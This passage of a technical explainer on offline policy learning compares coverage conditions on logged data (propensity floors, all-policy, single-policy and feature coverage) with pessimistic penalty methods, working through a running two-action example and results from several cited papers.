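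In adaptively collected data, the floor can fall over time. If the smallest propensity at step $t$ is at least proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, earlier work that Jin and colleagues cite bounds the greedy loss by a multiple of $\sqrt{v/n^{1-\lambda}}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a constant floor. Some bandit algorithms reduce exploration faster than this condition allows, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the data they collect.

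### Coverage of every candidate policy

A propensity floor applies even to actions that no candidate policy would take. All-policy coverage leaves those actions out. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^D(s,a)$ be the share of such records that the logging process produces. The *coverage coefficient* of the policy, also called the concentrability coefficient, is

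$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

All-policy coverage means that $C_\pi$ has a finite upper limit across all candidate policies. That limit can be in the thousands, so the size of the coefficient matters more than whether the condition holds.

In the running example, the coefficient is about 1.002 for "always choose A", 500 for "always choose B", and 5 for a policy that chooses B 1% of the time. If the learner considers only policies that choose B at most 1% of the time, the all-policy coefficient is therefore 5, although the smallest propensity is still 0.002.

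A floor of $\kappa$ keeps every coefficient at or below $1/\kappa$ when there is a single decision, but not when there are several. A policy that reaches a state only by taking the previous section's three rare actions in a row has a coefficient of about a million. In the two-step example, half of the logged episodes stop, so the policy that stops has a coefficient of 2. One episode in 1,000 continues and then takes a particular rare action, so the policy that does this has a coefficient of 1,000.

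The maximum can exaggerate the problem when a policy rarely departs from the log. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative, the average squared ratio $\mathbb{E}_{D}[(d^\pi/d^D)^2]$, which is never larger than $C_\pi$. For the policy that chooses B in one of ten situations and A in the other nine, the maximum is 500 but the average squared ratio is about 51. Dividing the 10,000 records by 51 gives about 196, the effective sample size from Kish's formula.

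For learning over many steps, Jiang and Xie prove the following guarantee. The learner estimates the value of every policy in a class $\Pi$, using a set $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its suboptimality is at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi\big)\,\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

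where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. As in the $2R$ guarantee, a single poorly covered candidate increases the bound for the whole class. In the two-step example, the 20 policies that end in a rare action raise the maximum from about 2 to 1,000, which makes the bound about 22 times larger.

Besides coverage, the theorem assumes *Bellman completeness*, meaning that if the learner computes exact training targets from any function in $\mathcal F$, the resulting function is also in $\mathcal F$. Without this assumption, bootstrapping can fail even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a standard method for estimating one policy's value diverges, even though its function class has a single parameter and contains the true value function. Enlarging the class can break completeness, so a more flexible model is not always safer.

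### Why greedy value learning needs coverage of its own output

Q-learning doesn't evaluate each policy separately. It learns one set of action values $f$ and returns the policy $\pi_f$, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. To see what coverage this requires, let

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big]$$

be the exact training target for $f$. The difference $f-\mathcal Tf$ is the *Bellman error*. It is zero everywhere if $f$ is the true $Q^*$.

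The three-part split of suboptimality for a single decision also applies here. The estimate is now $V_f(\pi)$, the value that $f$ implies for a policy at the start of an episode. The middle part, $V_f(\pi^*)-V_f(\pi_f)$, is again never positive. The other two are errors in the values of the best policy and the learned policy. Each depends on the Bellman errors in the states and actions that the policy visits, because an error at one step carries over to the value at the start. This gives the inequality in Jiang and Xie's survey:

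$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_f)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal Tf]\Big).$$

The first average is over the steps of the best policy, and it is large if $f$ undervalues them. The second is over the steps of the learned policy, and it is large if $f$ overvalues them. Training, however, makes the squared Bellman error small on average over the log. The coverage coefficient connects the two, since for any policy

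$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal Tf]\big|\le\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f-\mathcal Tf)^2\big]}.$$

A small error on the log therefore guarantees a small loss only if both $C_{\pi^*}$ and $C_{\pi_f}$ are moderate.

In the two-step example, suppose one rare action's value is estimated at 1 when it is really 0.40, and the other errors are negligible. The learner estimates that continuing is worth 1 and chooses it over stopping, which is worth 0.80. The best policy stops, so the first average contributes nothing. The learned policy continues and takes the rare action, where the Bellman error is 0.60. Without discounting, the inequality bounds the loss at 0.60. The actual loss is 0.40, and the difference of 0.20 is the middle part that the inequality drops.

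The rare action occurs in one logged episode in 1,000, so this error adds only $0.36/1000=0.00036$ to the mean squared error per episode. Multiplying that by the coefficient of 1,000 and taking the square root gives the original error of 0.60.

It is natural to require that the log cover the best policy, because the log must contain some information about good behaviour. It is harder to assume that the log covers $\pi_f$, because $\pi_f$ depends on the noise in the log and nobody knows it in advance. Theorems about greedy value learning therefore assume that the log covers every policy that some function in $\mathcal F$ could produce.

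### A tree that no log can cover

In some environments, no log design can achieve all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every action leads to a new state and no two paths meet. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $A^H$ paths, and each is a separate policy.

With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 paths. The log's final steps are split among the endpoints of these paths, so at least one endpoint gets at most 1 in 1,048,576 of them. A policy that follows the path to that endpoint always finishes there, so its coefficient is at least 1,048,576. This holds for any log, including one designed with full knowledge of the tree. A logging policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 has the highest possible propensity floor, but its all-policy coefficient is over a million.

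The coefficient for one good policy can be small in the same tree. If half of the logged episodes follow the best path, the best policy's coefficient is at most 2. All-policy coverage is partly an assumption about the environment, because it requires different policies to pass through many of the same states.

Policies can overlap in this way even when there are very many states. Jiang and Xie describe environments in which the current state and action affect the probabilities of the next state through only $d$ features. For any class of policies in such an environment, some log has an all-policy coefficient of at most $Ad$. With 25 actions and ten features, this is 250 regardless of the number of states. But the factor $A$ comes from assuming that the log contains every action equally often. If the log covered the same states but its smallest propensity were 0.002, the limit would be 5,000.

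### Coverage of actions that some model ranks first

A learner that fits a reward model and takes the action the model ranks first can never choose an action that no model in its class ranks first. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this in *Pointwise or Pairwise* to give a weaker sufficient condition for greedy selection in contextual bandits, and they credit the general idea to earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Chen and Jiang.

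Let $\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(x)$ be the set of actions that at least one model in the class $\mathcal F$ ranks first in situation $x$, including ties. The restricted coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal F}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(x)}\frac{1}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big],$$

and the suboptimality of greedy selection is at most

$$2\sqrt{C_{\mathcal F}-1}\;\gamma_n.$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is an upper bound on the model's root-mean-square error over the log, excluding any error that is the same for all actions in a situation, because such errors don't change which action ranks first.

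The proof compares the learner's action, which the fitted model ranks highest, with the best action, which the true model ranks highest. Lee and colleagues assume that the class contains the true model, apart from differences that affect all actions in a situation equally, so both actions belong to $\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(x)$. The loss is at most the sum of the errors on these two actions, so errors on actions outside the set don't matter. The error on an action with propensity $e$ is at most $\sqrt{1/e-1}$ times the root-mean-square error in that situation, which gives the square root in the bound.

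In the running example, either action might rank first, so $C_{\mathcal F}$ is 500 and the condition doesn't help. Suppose instead that there is a third action C with propensity 0.1, A has propensity 0.898, and every model in the class ranks B below A or C. The restricted coefficient is then 10, and the factor $\sqrt{C_{\mathcal F}-1}$ falls from about 22 to 3. This guarantee would be the same even if the log had no records of B.

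How much coverage the log needs depends on the shape of the models. For example, if in every model the benefit of a drug rises or falls in a straight line with the dose, only the lowest and highest doses can rank first. The log then needs good coverage of these two doses and none of the doses in between. In practice, the extreme doses are often the rarest. If the best dose is in the middle, the assumption that the true model is in the class also fails. A narrower class of models therefore reduces the coverage that the guarantee requires, but makes this assumption more likely to be false.

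### Coverage of one good policy

*Single-policy coverage* limits the coefficient of only one policy, usually the best one. In a bandit with a single situation, this coefficient is $C^*=1/\pi_0(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the best action. It is 1.002 in the running example, and it would be 500 if B were the better action. Chen and colleagues point out that when the coefficient is close to 1, the log resembles an expert's behaviour, so imitating the log may be enough.

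This condition is not sufficient for greedy selection, as Chen and colleagues show with a two-action example. The first action has a mean reward of 1 and the second a mean reward of 0, both with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The log records the first action $N-1$ times and the second once, so $C^*$ approaches 1 as the log grows. Greedy selection chooses the second action if its single reward is higher than the first action's average. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every $N$, and for long logs it is about 0.16.

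This failure can occur with far fewer actions than in Rashidinejad and colleagues' example, but only if the rare action's share of the log shrinks as the log grows. That would happen if a system tried the action once and then never again.

Pessimism, which means choosing by a lower confidence bound on value instead of the point estimate, needs only single-policy coverage. But no method can succeed without that coverage in general. Changing one number in the running example shows why. Suppose A's success rate is 0.55 and B's is either 0.40 or 0.70, but nobody knows which. In either case, choosing the wrong action lowers the success rate by 0.15. The only evidence about B is its two or so records in the log.

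No statistical test can reliably tell the two cases apart. For any rule, the chance of wrongly choosing B in the first case and the chance of wrongly choosing A in the second add up to at least 68%, so at least one of them is 34% or more, which gives an expected loss of about 0.05. A cautious rule can nearly always be right in the first case, but only by being wrong more often in the second.

Jin and colleagues give a general lower bound for classes of policies. Consider all problems in which the best policy's actions have propensities of at least $c$. For any learner, there is such a problem and logging policy for which the expected suboptimality is at least

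$$0.12\sqrt{\frac{v}{c\,n}},$$

provided that $v/(cn)$ is at most 1.5. Here $v$ is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. For two actions in one situation and a log of 1,000 records, the bound is 0.085 if $c=0.002$ and only 0.004 if $c=0.998$. Rashidinejad and colleagues, who introduced the single-policy coefficient, proved lower bounds of the same kind.

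These are worst-case results, so a learner may still do well in a particular problem where the best policy has poor coverage, for example by choosing a well-covered policy that is nearly as good. If B's true value were 0.56 instead of 0.40, B would be the best action and have a coefficient of 500, but a learner that chose A would lose only 0.01. Jin and colleagues, and Jiang and Xie, give guarantees for pessimism that allow for this by comparing the learner with any well-covered policy instead of only the best policy. The log must therefore cover at least one policy whose value is close to the best.

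### Coverage of feature directions

So far, a record of one action has counted as evidence only about that action. If values are linear in known features, it can also be evidence about other actions. Suppose the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ an unknown list of weights. The log then has to cover the combinations of features that a policy uses, but it doesn't need to contain the policy's actions.

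One measure that Jiang and Xie give is

$$\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\phi^\top],$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features under policy $\pi$. If each action has its own separate feature, as in the running example, the measure is still 500 for "always choose B". It becomes smaller only when actions share features.

For example, suppose half of the logged patients received dose 1 of a drug, half received dose 2, and the expected reward is a straight-line function of the dose. Nobody received dose 3, so the ordinary coverage coefficient of a policy that gives dose 3 is infinite. But because the function is a straight line, the expected reward of dose 3 is twice that of dose 2 minus that of dose 1, and the log can be used to estimate both. The feature-based measure for dose 3 is 10, so the resulting estimate has the same variance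 as an average over a tenth of the log. For dose 10, the measure rises to 290, because errors in the slope change the estimate more at doses further from the logged ones.

Greedy selection still needs this kind of coverage for every policy it might output. The requirement is easier to meet with features, because a log that covers a few independent directions covers every policy. For example, two doses determine a straight line, however many doses the learner considers. But if the log contains dose 1 with propensity 0.998 and dose 2 with propensity 0.002, the measure is 500 for dose 2 again, and about 2,000 for dose 3.

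A nearly deterministic log can have good feature coverage if the usual action differs between situations. One hospital might nearly always give dose 1 and another dose 2. Pooling their records covers both feature directions, but only if the hospitals' patients would respond alike to the same dose. If their baseline success rates differ, the model needs a separate baseline for each hospital. It then has to estimate the dose's effect from the rare cases when a hospital departed from its usual dose, so most of the benefit of pooling disappears.

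The result also depends on the line being straight. If the drug becomes toxic above dose 2, a longer log will give a more precise but still wrong estimate for dose 3. Feature coverage can therefore make up for missing records only under an assumption that the log may be unable to test.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

The table applies to single-decision problems. "Sufficient" means the loss approaches zero as the log grows, if the coefficient stays bounded and the theorem's other assumptions hold.

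| What the log covers | Greedy selection | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, through a propensity floor | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Every candidate policy | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Every action that some model ranks first | Sufficient if the class contains the true model | Sufficient if the class contains the true model |
| The best policy only | Not sufficient | Sufficient |
| No policy close to the best | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |

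None of the first three conditions is strictly necessary for greedy selection to work. If B always failed, its average would be zero in every log, and greedy selection would choose A even with a single record of B. Jin and colleagues describe control of the worst error among all candidates as necessary for the greedy approach. That is right for a guarantee that must hold for every pattern of rewards, but a particular problem can be easier. However, an analyst with two records of B usually can't tell whether the problem is an easy one.

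With several decisions, a propensity floor is sufficient in principle if the number of steps is fixed, but the records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as in the combination lock. Greedy value learning still works if the log covers every candidate and Bellman completeness holds. Covering one good policy is still enough for pessimism, but the learner also needs a valid lower bound on the value of every other policy, including those with hardly any records.

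## Does penalizing uncertain estimates solve the problem?

Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from each point estimate before choosing the highest. The penalty is larger for actions and policies with less evidence in the log, so an average that is high by luck over two records no longer beats a good average over a thousand. This prevents most of the failures described so far if the log covers a good policy. The main difficulty is deciding how large the penalty should be.

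### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

For plain averages, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* uses the penalty

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $N(a)$ is the number of records of action $a$, and $\delta$ is the chance of error that the analyst accepts. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An action's average differs from its true value by more than $b(a)$ with probability at most $\delta/K$, so all $K$ averages are within their penalties with probability at least $1-\delta$. The average minus the penalty is a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true value is very unlikely to fall below.

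In the running example with $\delta=0.001$, the penalty is 0.064 for A's 998 records and 1.44 for B's two. If A's average is 0.55, its penalized score is about 0.49. B's score is at most $1-1.44=-0.44$, even if both of its records are successes. Even with only successes, B would need at least 16 records to overtake A, and fewer than one log in a billion contains that many. Greedy selection on the unpenalized averages chooses B in about 25% of logs.

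Extra rare actions do little harm to penalized selection, because the penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $K$. With 20 rare actions instead of one, greedy selection is wrong more than 99% of the time, but the lower confidence bound for A falls only to about 0.48, and a rare action would need 20 successes out of 20 to beat it.

The guarantee takes three steps to prove. Suppose that every estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ is within $R(\pi)$ of the true value $V(\pi)$, and that $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$. Then

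$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the estimate for the chosen policy is too high by at most $R(\hat\pi)$. The second holds because the chosen policy has the highest score, and the third because the estimate for the best policy is too low by at most $R(\pi^*)$. The suboptimality is therefore at most $2R(\pi^*)$, twice the uncertainty of the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty of the chosen policy, whereas the guarantee for greedy selection has to account for the candidate with the most uncertain estimate.

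For the running example, the greedy guarantee with these penalties is $2\times1.44=2.88$, which is useless. The pessimistic guarantee is $2\times0.064=0.129$. Choosing B would lose 0.15 relative to A, which exceeds this guarantee, so the learner must choose A whenever the bounds hold. If B were the better action, the pessimistic guarantee would also be 2.88, and the learner would almost never choose B.

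Penalized scores can fall below zero, even though rewards can't. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores −1. An action with a single success scores slightly worse, at −1.04. This ranking doesn't affect the choice while A is available, but it illustrates a warning from Gabbianelli and colleagues. If penalties are too large, a learner may prefer a policy that has never earned a recorded reward to one with a positive but uncertain estimate.

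### Penalties based on propensities

Counting records doesn't work when most situations occur only once. *Pessimistic policy learning*, the method of Jin and colleagues, calculates the penalty for a whole policy from the propensities instead. It starts from doubly robust estimates and subtracts $\beta\,V_{\max}(\pi)$, where $\beta$ sets the overall size of the penalty and $V_{\max}(\pi)$ is the largest of three quantities. With $e_i$ for the propensity of the action that policy $\pi$ would take in the $i$th situation, they are

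$$V_s=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i:\,a_i=\pi(x_i)}\frac1{e_i^2}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad V_p=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{e_i}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad V_h=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{e_i^3}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The first, $V_s$, measures the noise from the records that match the policy. $V_s$ is zero for an action missing from the log, so the second, $V_p$, adds the noise expected from the propensities alone. The third, $V_h$, allows for random variation in $V_s$ and is usually the smallest. None of them uses the rewards, so a run of lucky successes can't make an action look better understood than it is. In the running example, $V_{\max}$ is 0.032 for "always choose A" and 0.71 for "always choose B" if the log contains two records of B.

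Jin and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most $2\beta V_{\max}(\pi^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\beta\ge10\sqrt{2\big(v\ln(nK^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\big)},$$

where $v$ is the Natarajan dimension of the class of policies. The other policies can have arbitrarily small propensities. If the best policy's propensities are at least $c$, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{v/(cn)}$ apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound in the previous section.

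The constant is too large for most real logs. In the running example, the theorem requires a $\beta$ of about 60, which makes the penalty for A about 1.9, nearly twice the largest possible reward. The log would need about 900,000 records before the guarantee fell below 0.15, even though nearly every record is of the best action. Analysts therefore use a much smaller $\beta$ and give up the formal guarantee.

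The table shows the effect of $\beta$ in the running example with inverse propensity estimates. For the last column, the true values are swapped, so B is worth 0.55 and A is worth 0.40.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing B when B is worse | Chance of choosing B when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 19% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

A penalty of 0.5 barely protects against the wrong switch, while a penalty of 2 makes the learner always keep A. No value does well in both columns, because about two records of B are too few to tell reliably whether to switch to B or keep A.

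Jin and colleagues choose $\beta$ by cross-validation. They train policies with several values of $\beta$ on one part of the log and keep the value whose policies have the highest estimates on the rest. For adaptively collected data, they train on earlier records and test on later ones, reserving at least the last quarter of the log for testing. This procedure found nearly the best $\beta$ in their simulations, but they have no theory for it. When an action has only two records, cross-validation is as unreliable as any other held-out test.

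### Logs from algorithms that stop exploring

Pessimism is especially useful for data from bandit algorithms that reduce exploration too fast for the guarantees for greedy policies to apply. One example is Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far.

Under pessimism, only the propensities of the best policy's actions matter. If these fall no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, where $t$ is the step and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, Jin and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\sqrt{v/n^{1-\gamma}}$, up to logarithmic factors. If an algorithm keeps choosing the best action at a steady rate, the pessimistic bound shrinks as fast as it would if every action's propensity had a constant floor, even if the propensities of bad actions fall quickly. This advantage disappears if early bad luck makes the algorithm abandon the best action.

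Their simplest simulation has five actions and a fixed logging policy, with 1,000 runs for each log size. When the best action made up 90% of the log and three of the others made up 1% each, greedy selection often missed the best action and pessimism did better. Pessimism also did better when the best action made up 10% of the log and a nearly equal one made up 80%. It often missed the best action too, but it chose the nearly equal one instead. When all five actions were equally common, the two methods performed about the same.

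A second set of simulations has ten actions and uses decision trees as policies. In one of them, each suboptimal action has propensity $0.1t^{-\alpha}$ at step $t$. Greedy selection had trouble at $\alpha=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.6$ but did better at $\alpha=0.8$. In the first 1,000 steps, a given suboptimal action appears about ten times at $\alpha=0.4$ but only once or twice at $\alpha=0.8$. Moderately rare actions can therefore be more dangerous than extremely rare ones, because an action that never appears in the log can't have a lucky result. But when Jin and colleagues fixed the small propensities at 0.001 and used large logs, a few chance records again caused huge errors.

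Large penalties also hurt performance in these simulations. When the logging policy alternated between mostly good and mostly bad actions, a small penalty beat greedy selection, but a large one did not. When the log rarely contained the best actions, both penalized and greedy selection did poorly.

With Thompson sampling as the logging policy, the pessimistic policy outperformed the greedy one in every version of the simulation in which the sampler's reward model was correct. Some versions set a minimum propensity that shrank as the log size $n$ grew. When this minimum was proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, the greedy policy got worse with more data.

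Jin and colleagues then used 33 public classification datasets, treating each class as an action with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They collected the data with a Thompson sampler and chose $\beta$ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.1 and 15. Pessimism beat greedy selection on many of the datasets. The gains were largest when the propensity floor fell as $n^{-0.5}$ or $n^{-0.8}$, and the methods performed about equally at $n^{-0.2}$. These results are good evidence that pessimism limits the damage from large weights, but weaker evidence about noisy rewards, since the noise was small compared with the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

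### Unknown and zero propensities

These results are for an analyst who knows the propensities. If B's true propensity is 0.002 but the analyst uses 0.0005, each success adds 2 to B's inverse propensity estimate instead of 0.5. The penalty also increases, but too little to compensate, so with $\beta=1$ the chance of wrongly choosing B rises from 2% to about 14%. Jin and colleagues expect that extending their method to estimated propensities will be difficult. The penalty would also have to cover the error in the propensities, and the actions for which the penalty matters most have the fewest records.

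Pessimistic policy learning gives a policy a value of minus infinity if it would take an action with propensity zero in any logged situation. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, object that this discards useful information. Their penalty instead includes the share of logged situations in which the policy would take such an action. If that share is 1% and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this part of the penalty is only 0.01. They also extend the factor-of-two guarantee to goals other than the average reward, such as a trade-off between the reward's average and variance.

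### Penalizing the observed variance

An older approach estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the weighted results. Swaminathan and Joachims introduced it in 2015 under the name *counterfactual risk minimization*. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, write it in terms of losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The learner minimizes

$$\hat L(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2(\pi)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

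where $\hat L(\pi)$ is the inverse propensity estimate of the policy's loss, $\hat\sigma^2(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the weighted losses and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. Adding a penalty to a loss has the same purpose as subtracting one from a reward.

In nearly deterministic logs, the sample variance can be far too small. In the running example, suppose a failure has loss 1 and a success has loss 0. About 30% of logs contain no failure of B. In those logs, every weighted loss for "always choose B" is zero, so the estimated loss and the penalty are both zero, and the learner chooses B. The full theoretical bound has an extra term to cover such cases, but that term depends on the largest weight among all the policies, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one the learner chooses.

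The same kind of penalty works much better here with rewards instead of losses. Two successes of B give an estimate of 1 but a large sample variance, so with $\delta=0.001$ the penalty is about 1.95. The propensity-based penalty of Jin and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because $V_p$ stays at 0.71 whatever the log contains.

Variance penalties are also slow to optimize, and they generally require policies that change smoothly with their parameters. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler penalty, $\beta$ times the average of

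$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

In the running example, this sum is about 1 for "always choose A" and 500 for "always choose B". The penalty is an average over records, so the learner can use standard classification software that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others.

Wang and colleagues compared the two penalties with no penalty on four classification datasets, each under 24 combinations of log size, number of actions, type of loss and logging policy. The simpler penalty gave a median improvement of 11.7% over no penalty. The variance penalty gave 19.1%, but only across the set-ups where it could run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In a second experiment, with continuous actions, the median improvements across set-ups where both penalties could run were 15.8% for the simpler penalty and 25.2% for the variance penalty.

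On a letter recognition dataset with 26 actions and propensities as low as about 0.004, the average loss was 0.455 without a penalty, 0.316 with the simpler penalty and 0.324 with the variance penalty. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the losses were 0.264, 0.220 and 0.204, in the same order. These figures are for inverse propensity estimates and logs of about 100,000 records.

Wang and colleagues conclude that analysts should always use pessimism. Their experiments support this for logs like theirs, where the simpler penalty almost never did worse than no penalty. But all the data came from converted classification and regression problems, and the researchers note that the results were sensitive to choices such as the optimizer. They tuned the penalties on a held-out half of each log, using a pessimistic bound to compare the candidates. This is safer than comparing plain estimates, which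 would bring back the winner's curse during tuning.

### Guarding only against overestimates

The proof of the factor-of-two guarantee has to limit overestimation for every policy the learner might choose, but it has to limit underestimation only for the best policy, because underestimating a bad policy does no harm.

Gabbianelli and colleagues use this asymmetry to analyse their smoother alternative to clipping, which adds a constant $\gamma$ to every propensity. The learner simply chooses the policy with the highest resulting estimate $\tilde V(\pi)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

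$$\tilde V(\pi)-V(\pi)\le\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\gamma n},\qquad V(\pi)-\tilde V(\pi)\le\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\gamma n}+2\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi).$$

Here $C_\gamma(\pi)$ is the average over situations of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\mu(x,a)/(\pi_0(a\mid x)+\gamma)$, a coverage measure that also counts rewards. The limit on overestimation is the same for every policy, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking. This is why the method needs no separate penalty. Adding the two limits, the second of them for the best policy only, gives

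$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{\gamma n}+2\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi^*).$$

The suggested value is $\gamma=\sqrt{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, or about 0.091 in the running example with $\delta=0.001$. It reduces B's weight from 500 to about 11, so each success adds only 0.011 to B's estimate. A's estimate is about 0.50, so B would need about 47 successes for its estimate to exceed A's. The loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.18. Even $\gamma=0.002$, which only halves B's weight, reduces the error rate from 19% to about 5%.

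The method is also easier to tune. Gabbianelli and colleagues tested it on a letter-recognition dataset with a million records, using 20 logging policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly deterministic and 20 settings for each learner. Most settings worked well for their method and for ordinary clipping. The simpler penalty of Wang and colleagues was much more sensitive to its setting, because some propensities were as low as $10^{-100}$. At that propensity, even $\beta=10^{-20}$ gives a penalty of about $10^{80}$, which overwhelms the rewards.

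The argument requires rewards that can't be negative. With negative rewards, the added constant raises estimates instead of lowering them, as clipping does.

### Copying the most frequent action

When the logging policy is already good, a learner can ignore the rewards and choose the action that appears most often. In a problem with one situation, if the log contains the best action with probability $p$ above one half, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows that the expected loss is at most

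$$\big(4p(1-p)\big)^{n/2}.$$

This limit shrinks exponentially with the length of the log, whereas the guarantee for lower confidence bounds shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. With $p=2/3$, the limit is about 0.003 for 100 records and practically zero for 1,000. For two actions and $\delta=0.001$, the guarantee for lower confidence bounds is still about 0.22 at 1,000 records. In the running example, $p$ is 0.998, so ten records are enough to make copying almost certain to succeed.

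Copying the most frequent action in the logs fails when a different action is best, and more data makes this mistake more certain. Choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound still works in that case if the best action has enough records.

Pessimism becomes greedy selection when the penalty is very small and copying when it is very large. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove in the same paper that no single penalty size is optimal both when the best action makes up two thirds of the log and when it makes up one sixth. To match the exponential rate in the first case, the penalty has to grow so quickly with the size of the log that learning is too slow to be optimal in the second.

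With $S$ situations, where $S$ is at least 2, copying loses this advantage in the worst case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss of the pessimistic learner is then at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{n}}+\frac Sn,$$

where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. No method has a better worst-case rate. When $C^*$ is close to 1, the first term nearly vanishes and the loss shrinks as $1/n$, much faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. The learner achieves this without knowing $C^*$.

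However, the penalty in this theorem has a very large constant. For an action with $N$ records in a given situation, the penalty is $\sqrt{2000\ln(2SK/\delta)/N}$. With ten situations, two actions, 1,000 records of an action and $\delta=0.001$, it is about 4.6, although rewards are at most 1. At this log size, the rule chooses the action with the smallest penalty, which in practice is the most frequent one.

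### Pessimism over several decisions

In tasks with a sequence of decisions, the learner can subtract an uncertainty penalty every time it updates an action value. The value passed back to earlier states then already includes the penalty, so a lucky result late in an episode no longer inflates the estimated values of earlier decisions.

The two-step example has 23 state-action pairs, so $\ln(46/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2K/\delta)$ in the penalty. With $\delta=0.001$, action A in the second state scores about 0.475, while a rare action with two successes scores below zero. The learner therefore values the second state at about 0.475. After another penalty of 0.073 for the first step, continuing scores about 0.40 and stopping about 0.73. The learner correctly stops, and it would also correctly choose A if it reached the second state. Double estimation usually stops correctly but would choose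 the wrong action in the second state.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives guarantees for this kind of value learning when the states and actions are few enough to count. Apart from logarithmic factors and a narrow range of $C^*$ just above 1, the loss is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\,n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor and $S$ the number of states. Only the best policy needs coverage, but the dependence on the horizon is severe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ is ten billion. The paper's lower bound has $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ instead, or one million, so part of this may be a limitation of the proof.

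The penalty is harder to calculate with neural networks because most states never repeat, leaving the learner no counts to base it on. Practical methods therefore use substitutes. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log. Other methods keep the new policy close to the logged actions or build a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment. Wang and colleagues list several such methods as lacking statistical guarantees. If the penalty is smaller than the network's real error, the first step of the factor-of-two proof fails, and the learner can again choose an overestimated action.

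Staying too close to the log is also a common error. If a log contains mostly poor decisions and a few good ones, a learner that must stay close to the average record will copy the poor ones. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) calls this unnecessary conservativeness and gives each record a weight $w(s,a)$ in the part of the objective that keeps the policy close to the log. Giving larger weights to records from successful behaviour has the same effect as using a log with more of that behaviour. It is hard to know which records should get the extra weight, since a rare success may again be luck.

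### Changing only what a test can confirm

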